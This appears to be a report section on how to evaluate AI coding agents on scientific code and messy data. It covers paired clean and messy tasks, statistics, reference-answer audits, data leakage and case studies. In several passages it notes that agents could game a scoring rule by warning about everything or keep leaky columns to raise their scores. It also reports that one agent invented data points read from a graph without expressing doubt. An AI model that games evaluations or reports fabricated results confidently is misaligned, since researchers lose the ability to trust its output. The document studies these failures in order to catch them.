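Raghavan and Mallick tried to improve scientific code without testing its results. Their system, MOSAIC, starts from a few solved SciCode problems. A model turns the solutions into outlines of the reasoning, then uses these as examples when it plans a solution to a new problem. It writes the code from the plan, and a debugging step runs the code and repairs only syntax errors and failed imports.

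With GPT-4o, MOSAIC solved 12 of SciCode's 65 test problems, compared with 7 for the standard procedure. With Claude Sonnet 4, the number rose from 9 to 13. These are old models, and the original SciCode tests reject many correct programs, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the improvement suggests that worked examples help when there are no test cases.

Most of MOSAIC's remaining failures were programs that ran but returned a value that didn't match the reference. This is expected because the debugging step removes crashes but can't detect a wrong number.

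Checking the length of the output could have caught one of the errors that Raghavan and Mallick describe, even if nobody knew what the entries should be. The task was to combine two vectors with two entries each into a single vector, which must have 2 × 2 = 4 entries. The standard procedure produced a program that returned only two. MOSAIC got this task right but includes no tests of this kind, so how much they would improve its scores is unknown.

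### When the tests repeat the program's mistake

A model that misses a case when writing a program may miss it again when writing the tests. For example, if a model doesn't account for the fill value of −999 in the ocean grid, its range test may well take the smallest and largest values from all four cells. The wrong result of −234.75 then passes the test because it lies between −999 and 30.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that this happens. The researchers collected faulty programs that five smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for HumanEval+ and two other benchmarks. For each task they kept the program that failed the fewest official tests, so the bugs were hard to find. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation in which it had apparently just written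 the faulty program, or in a new conversation that included only the task description.

Tests written in the continued conversation caught about 14 per cent of the faults, and tests written in the new one caught 25 per cent. All five models did better in the new conversation. Asking a model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its own tests did not make up for having seen the code. When told to check its own tests, Haiku wrote nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults.

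The tests that followed the faulty code ran about the same share of its lines, and they often used inputs that exposed the fault. The models probably copied the program's wrong output into the test as the expected answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports this kind of copying directly. Properties and metamorphic relations may be less vulnerable because they don't require the model to state an exact output, but Konstantinou and colleagues didn't test them.

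Even in a new conversation, the models missed three-quarters of the faults. They may have missed some because they misunderstand the task the same way each time they read it, and others because their tests are weak. Separating these causes would require having other models write tests for the same programs. Using a second model may also help in practice. In the finite element study, the best results came from giving the two jobs to different models.

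The results of Jing and colleagues suggest that changing the instructions can help as much as changing the model. With the instructions for property-based tests, Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 317 of the 365 planted bugs. Adding the tests it wrote under the open-ended instructions brought the total to 347, and adding the tests from all seven other models, under both sets of instructions, brought it to 363. Counting in this order exaggerates the benefit of the open-ended instructions, since other models could also find some of those 30 extra bugs. Still, a researcher with access to only one model can find many more bugs by using both sets of instructions.

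Testing from the written requirements also finds partly different bugs than testing from the code alone. Shukla and colleagues had Opus 5 test 25 applications that other agents had built. In one procedure, it read the requirements and wrote down what must always be true before opening the code. In the other, it used only the code. Of the 169 probable bugs it found, 70 turned up under both procedures, 56 only under the first and 43 only under the second. Another model judged whether the bugs were real, and people confirmed its judgement in a sample of 25.

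The bugs found only by reading the code often involved malformed input. In one application, the registration form checked a username exactly as typed, but the database stored a standardised spelling, so some users couldn't log in. The requirements didn't mention spelling. Similarly, a researcher may not think to mention a data file's fill value, but a test writer can find it in the file or in the code that reads it.

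Before any code exists for the ocean grid, a researcher could write down that land must not affect the mean, that −999 means no data and that larger cells count for more. A model that hasn't seen the program can turn these rules into tests, then look at the program and the file for inputs that might break them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a written description of the intended behaviour helped models write better tests, but that the tests still needed human review.

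## Designing an evaluation of an agent on research code

Testing a program can only show whether that program works. Before relying on an agent, a research group needs to know how often the agent fails on data like the group's own, and whether it fails because it overlooks defects in the data or because it notices them but can't handle them. An experiment with three versions of each task can distinguish these two causes.

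### Three versions of each task

Suppose a gauge measures a river's flow on five days, and the task is to compute the mean in cubic metres per second. In the messy versions, the gauge failed on the third day and recorded 0. According to the file's documentation, 0 means "no data".

| Version | Readings | Added to the request | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Nothing | 6 |
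| Messy, disclosed | 4, 5, 0, 7, 8 | "A 0 means that the gauge failed" | 6 |
| Messy, undisclosed | 4, 5, 0, 7, 8 | Nothing | 6 |

A program that treats the 0 as a measurement returns 4.8, which is wrong but plausible.

The drop in the pass rate from the clean version to the disclosed one measures handling, because the agent is told about the defect and only has to deal with it. The further drop to the undisclosed version measures detection. If an agent passes 90 per cent of clean tasks, 82 per cent of disclosed ones and 70 per cent of undisclosed ones, it loses 8 points to handling and 12 to detection. The group could recover up to 12 points by describing the defects in its files. RADAR always warned its models about defects, so its gap mostly reflects handling.

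The disclosure should describe the defect but not the repair, because giving the repair would leave the agent little to work out. In the undisclosed version, the agent must still be able to discover the defect, for example from the documentation. Besanson's agents could not, because they never saw the dates of the outdated prices. An agent can also notice a defect and carry on regardless, so the group should read the logs before attributing the whole second drop to failed detection.

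### What has to stay the same

Each version should run in a fresh session with the same model, tools, software and limits. Messy data usually takes more reasoning than clean data, so a tight limit could create a performance gap by itself, even if it is the same for every version. *ArrivalBench*, a 2026 test of whether agents' data-processing programs keep working over time, allowed every model 8,000 tokens of output. Models that reason at length used up this allowance on the longest tasks and returned nothing in 14 cases.

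The clean task should also take as many steps as the messy one. In the river example, the clean request could be for the mean without the third day. The agent then has to drop one reading, as in the messy versions, and the answer is still 6.

Another useful control is to run each task without its data file. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang et al., 2026) showed that models can solve a substantial portion of tasks in existing data science benchmarks without the data. Such tasks can't measure how an agent copes with messy data, so the group should drop them.

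The choice of defects also affects the results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which data-cleaning agents found errors within single rows but missed errors that spanned several. A benchmark with only single-row errors would make these agents look safer than they are. The group should write down its defects, scoring rules and planned comparisons before the first run, so that it can't keep adjusting the prompt or the output format until it gets the result it wants.

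### Auditing the reference answers

Experts should check every reference answer before an agent attempts the tasks, because faulty tests and answers can hide what models can do, as they did in SciCode. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in 2024 to fix problems in an earlier benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI says it dropped the benchmark because of flawed tests and leaks into training data. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

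Pairing the tasks doesn't remove this problem. If only the messy version has a wrong reference answer, a correct program will pass the clean version and fail the messy one, so the agent will appear to be weaker on messy data. Defects that leave the right answer unchanged, as in the river example, make wrong reference answers easier to spot.

The grading software needs an audit too. The grader in *ArrivalBench* couldn't read scripts that began with a comment, so it recorded four of them as missing and left them out of the results. Some of these scripts were silent failures, which the benchmark was meant to count.

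Many defects have more than one defensible repair. If the river readings are 4, 5, 0, 7 and 12, dropping the failed day's 0 gives a mean of 7. Estimating the missing flow as 6, halfway between its neighbours, gives 6.8. Two experts should independently list the acceptable repairs and the answer each repair produces, and the agent should pass if it reports any of these answers and names the matching repair. A list is safer than a wide tolerance, which might accept the results of mistakes. If the experts can't agree on a repair, the group can score the task both ways and report both results. If the data doesn't support any answer, the agent should stop and ask.

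### One hundred paired tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once in the clean version and once in the undisclosed messy version, with these results.

| | Passes messy | Fails messy |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes clean** | 65 | 25 |
| **Fails clean** | 5 | 5 |

The agent passes 90 clean tasks and 70 messy ones, a gap of 20 points. The 70 tasks with the same result in both versions don't contribute to the gap, which comes entirely from the 25 tasks that the agent passed only when clean and the 5 it passed only when messy. If b and c stand for these two numbers and n for the number of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

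√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(30 − 4) / 100 = 0.051,

or 5.1 points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, from 10 to 30 points.

McNemar's test asks whether chance alone could produce such a lopsided split. If the mess made no difference, each of the 30 tasks with different results would be equally likely to fall on either side. The test statistic is

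(b − c)² / (b + c) = 400 / 30 = 13.3,

far above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 experiments.

The group can therefore be confident that the messy versions are harder for this agent, but not about how much harder they are. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 tasks. The formula assumes the tasks are independent. If all 100 used the same few datasets, one misunderstood column could cause many failures at once, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

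### Why one run is not enough

The five tasks that the agent passed only when messy suggest that luck played a part, since a defect should rarely make a task easier. Luck probably also explains some of the 25 tasks it passed only when clean. An agent that solves a task half the time, whether the data is clean or messy, has a one in four chance of passing the clean version and failing the messy one.

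*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated 100 university-level data science questions and found especially large variation between runs in charts and predictive models, above all on medium and hard questions.

A test of code for PETSc, a library for solving large systems of equations on powerful computers, shows that a single run can be very misleading. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave three models six problems and one attempt at each, then repeated the whole test three times. They also had a second language model judge the quality of one saved set of programs. The table shows the original judge's scores for that set beside the averages over three runs.

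| Model | Saved set of programs | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 39.0 |

GPT-5.2 ranked first on the saved programs but last on average. Changing the judge moved the scores by at most 0.6 points, so luck in writing the code affected them far more than the choice of judge did. With only six problems, even the averages are uncertain.

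The group should average each task's repeated runs within each version, then compare the 100 pairs of averages. Five runs of 100 tasks don't amount to 500 tasks, because repetition reduces the effect of chance on each result but adds no new kinds of data.

The PETSc test also shows the value of a disclosed version. Its problem descriptions deliberately leave out facts that an expert would infer. For example, no version of one problem mentions that its equations are "stiff", meaning that some quantities change much faster than others and many ordinary methods need impractically small steps. Only six of the nine programs for this problem ran, and several of those were inaccurate. The scores can't show whether the models failed to recognise the stiffness or recognised it and chose poor settings. A version with one extra sentence disclosing the stiffness would have distinguished between these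 explanations.

Of the 54 attempts, 25 scored zero, all because the program didn't compile or crashed. The models didn't receive the error messages, so these results are for first drafts. An agent that could read the messages would probably have fixed some of these programs.

### When clean tasks are too easy

When two agents have different clean scores, measuring the drop in percentage points can make one look more sensitive to messy data than the other, even if the mess makes the tasks harder by the same factor for both. Suppose agent A passes 99 per cent of clean tasks, odds of 99 to 1, and agent B passes 75 per cent, odds of 3 to 1. If messy data divides both agents' odds by ten, A's pass rate falls 8 points to 91 per cent, and B's falls 52 points to 23 per cent.

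The comparison becomes less reliable if the clean tasks are so easy that both agents score 100 per cent, because one agent may have barely solved them while the other could have solved harder ones. If the first agent then loses more points on messy data, it will seem to have a particular weakness with such data, even though it might have lost just as many on harder clean tasks.

The group should therefore include clean tasks that the agents sometimes fail, report both pass rates and the gap between them, and compare changes in odds. It should also report an interval for any perfect score, because an agent with no failures in n independent tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, or 3 per cent for 100 tasks. This is a rule of thumb that *ArrivalBench* also applies.

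### Warnings, questions and silent errors

A pass rate counts all failures the same, although a researcher can act on a warning but not on an unnoticed error. An evaluation should therefore record four outcomes separately. The scores below are invented.

| Outcome on 100 messy tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 74 | 68 |
| Wrong, with a warning | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong, in silence | 20 | 4 |
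| Stopped to ask | 2 | 16 |

Agent A has a higher pass rate than agent B but makes five times as many silent errors. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to deal with a wrong answer that came with a warning, half an hour to answer a question, and s hours to deal with a silent error. The total time is 5 + 20s hours for A and 20 + 4s hours for B. B is the better choice whenever a silent error takes more than about 56 minutes to deal with, and one that reaches a published paper takes far longer.

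An agent could exploit this scoring by attaching a warning to everything. A warning should therefore earn credit only if it names the actual defect, and a general remark that the results may contain errors shouldn't count. The clean tasks provide a second check, since any warning or question there is probably a false alarm. The group should also record unnecessary warnings on right answers, because researchers soon learn to ignore an agent that always gives warnings.

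A single combined score can hide incorrect results. In the PETSc test, a program that runs gets a weighted score in which correctness counts for 35 per cent. The rest comes from speed, readable code, suitable methods and use of the library's conventions, so a program could score up to 65 out of 100 with no credit for correctness. One of Gemini's programs for the stiff equations scored 49.3 despite poor numerical accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report the categories separately for this reason.

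Deciding whether an agent stopped when it should have is harder than comparing numbers. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) pairs analyses that an agent should stop with similar ones that it should complete. The automatic scorer, which examined the steps an agent had executed, marked 17 per cent of the analyses that should be stopped and 90 per cent of those that should be completed as correct. Experts who assessed the same work marked 50 and 75 per cent as correct, which reduces the gap from 73 points to 25. Part of the disagreement between the scorer and the experts may come from invalid calculations that an agent ran but left out of its report. Language models were not an adequate substitute for the experts, because the three tested agreed with them only moderately.

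### When a mistake raises the score

An agent that builds a predictive model can raise its score through data leakage, a mistake in which the model learns from information it wouldn't have in real use. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop pneumonia, and its records include antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. A model that uses these prescriptions will do very well on old records but badly on new patients, who haven't been prescribed anything yet.

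Cleaning can cause leakage too. If a program fills blank cells with the average of the whole table before setting aside the test rows, those rows influence the training data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) recommends splitting the data first and computing these averages from the training rows alone.

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, reports on an October 2026 study of agents on 220 data science tasks. According to the summaries, most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, and stronger models and more elaborate agent software didn't change this. Leakage was also associated with higher reported accuracy, so ranking agents by accuracy would tend to reward it. The summaries don't give the strength of this association, and the failures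 counted may include trivial ones. The study is a good reason to check for leakage, but it gives little indication of how often agents' conclusions are wrong.

Leakage doesn't always raise the score, so a normal-looking result doesn't rule it out. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, one type of leakage inflated the score by 9.79 points on one dataset but had almost no effect on another, where the score without leakage was already close to perfect.

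The most direct protection is to test the finished model on data the agent has never seen. The hidden data must look as it would in real use, so in the hospital example the antibiotics column should be empty. A group can also give the agent data with no real pattern. No valid method can beat guessing on such data, so if the agent reports high accuracy, something has leaked. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes a related test, which alters data to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise.

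Agents can sometimes remove a leak once they know where it is. *LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build clinical prediction models. When a checking program named the columns causing the leak, one agent removed them, and the share of checks it passed rose from 0.50 to 1.00. This suggests that the agent had failed to detect the leak, or perhaps had kept those columns because they raised its score.

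### The missing human baseline

Without human scores, even a large gap between textbook problems and messy data can't show that an agent handles messy data badly, because the mess may be just as hard for people. Suppose an agent scores 90 per cent on textbook problems and 70 on messy data, while experienced analysts score 85 and 80. The agent loses 15 points more than the analysts, as we would expect if it had a particular weakness with messy data. If the analysts also lost 20 points, the agent would have no special weakness.

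No published study seems to have given people and agents the same data-cleaning or research coding tasks under equal conditions, with clean and messy versions of each task. Several studies come close to part of this design.

In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), eight machine-learning researchers searched for 36 errors planted in a paper written by an agent. All of them received the code behind the paper, and half had help from an AI auditor. This design measures whether the auditor helps people find errors, but not whether people would have made fewer errors than the agent. Eight participants are also too few to estimate rates precisely.

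Human error rates are easier to find for leakage. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) used an automatic tool to analyse more than 100,000 public notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, and detected leakage in nearly 30 per cent. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. A later count in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reached about 650 papers. These figures show that people make the mistake often, but they can't be compared with the results of the 220 agent tasks, which involved different work and a broader definition of failure.

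An agent can start each version of a task with no memory of the others, but a person who has seen the clean river data will spot the 0 at once. For a proper baseline, the analysts should therefore work in three groups. For each task, one group gets the clean version, another the disclosed version and the third the undisclosed version, and the groups rotate from task to task. With two people per version and an hour per attempt, 100 tasks would take 600 hours of skilled work and a random sample of 30 would take 180. The time required is probably one reason nobody has built such a baseline.

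The group must also decide which people to compare the agent with. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI for a programming task. More than half mentioned running the code to check it, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. A panel of careful specialists would therefore set a higher standard than ordinary practice does. A useful study might include such a panel, researchers following their usual practice, and researchers working with the agent, since most people will use it that way.

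### What happens in real projects

In a case from May 2026, a flaw in the instructions carried over into the code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to add two test cases to TMAP8, an Idaho National Laboratory program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fusion fuel, moves through materials. For the first, Claude Code had to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic. Radiation damage creates defects that trap tritium, and heating repairs the defects and frees it. The equation for trapped tritium therefore needs a term that subtracts the tritium released as the defects disappear.

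The published paper had left this term out, and so did the agent. The program ran but overestimated the trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing uncovered the mistake, which automated checks alone had not revealed. Any evaluation that took its reference answer from the same paper would have marked the faulty program correct. The group should therefore include a few tasks whose source document contains a known error, and have an expert derive the reference answer independently.

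In the second case, an OpenAI agent had to read experimental measurements off a published graph. It left out some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers eventually did the job by hand. The agent's output would count as "wrong, in silence" in the scoring above.

Bhave and colleagues also give a rough comparison with human work, which they warn was uncontrolled. A developer with an agent and little knowledge of the particular model took about six hours on a test case, while an experienced contributor had needed four or five days for a similar one. The comparison covers speed but not accuracy, and the two people worked on different cases.

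OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026) is a field report on eight projects in which researchers used agents to update or rewrite scientific software, mostly for the life sciences. Checking the code had replaced writing it as the main bottleneck. The agents handled well-defined requests effectively but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid, and they often sounded confident when they were clearly wrong.

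OpenAI sells Codex, the agent used in all eight projects, and the project teams wrote the case studies after finishing the work. Both facts are reasons to discount the praise, and the projects aren't a representative sample. The admissions of error deserve more weight because they run against OpenAI's interest. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reached a similar view from its own benchmarking. It uses AI for well-defined jobs, including joining messy data, but leaves questions of judgement and method to people.

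One of the eight projects shows why the choice of check matters. A team used an agent to rewrite bayesm, a statistics package, in a faster programming language. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the new version of one method contained a bug that earlier comparisons had missed. The researchers found it only when they ran the program on thousands of synthetic datasets whose correct results they already knew.

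In another project, an agent rebuilt STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. The new program gave the same result as the original for more than 99.8 per cent of 10,000 yeast fragments. This is good evidence that it matches the original on ordinary input, but much weaker evidence that it does so on unusual input. If one fragment in 1,000 were unusual, a program could get every unusual fragment wrong and still agree with the original 99.9 per cent of the time. An evaluation of messy data has to include enough unusual cases to score them separately.
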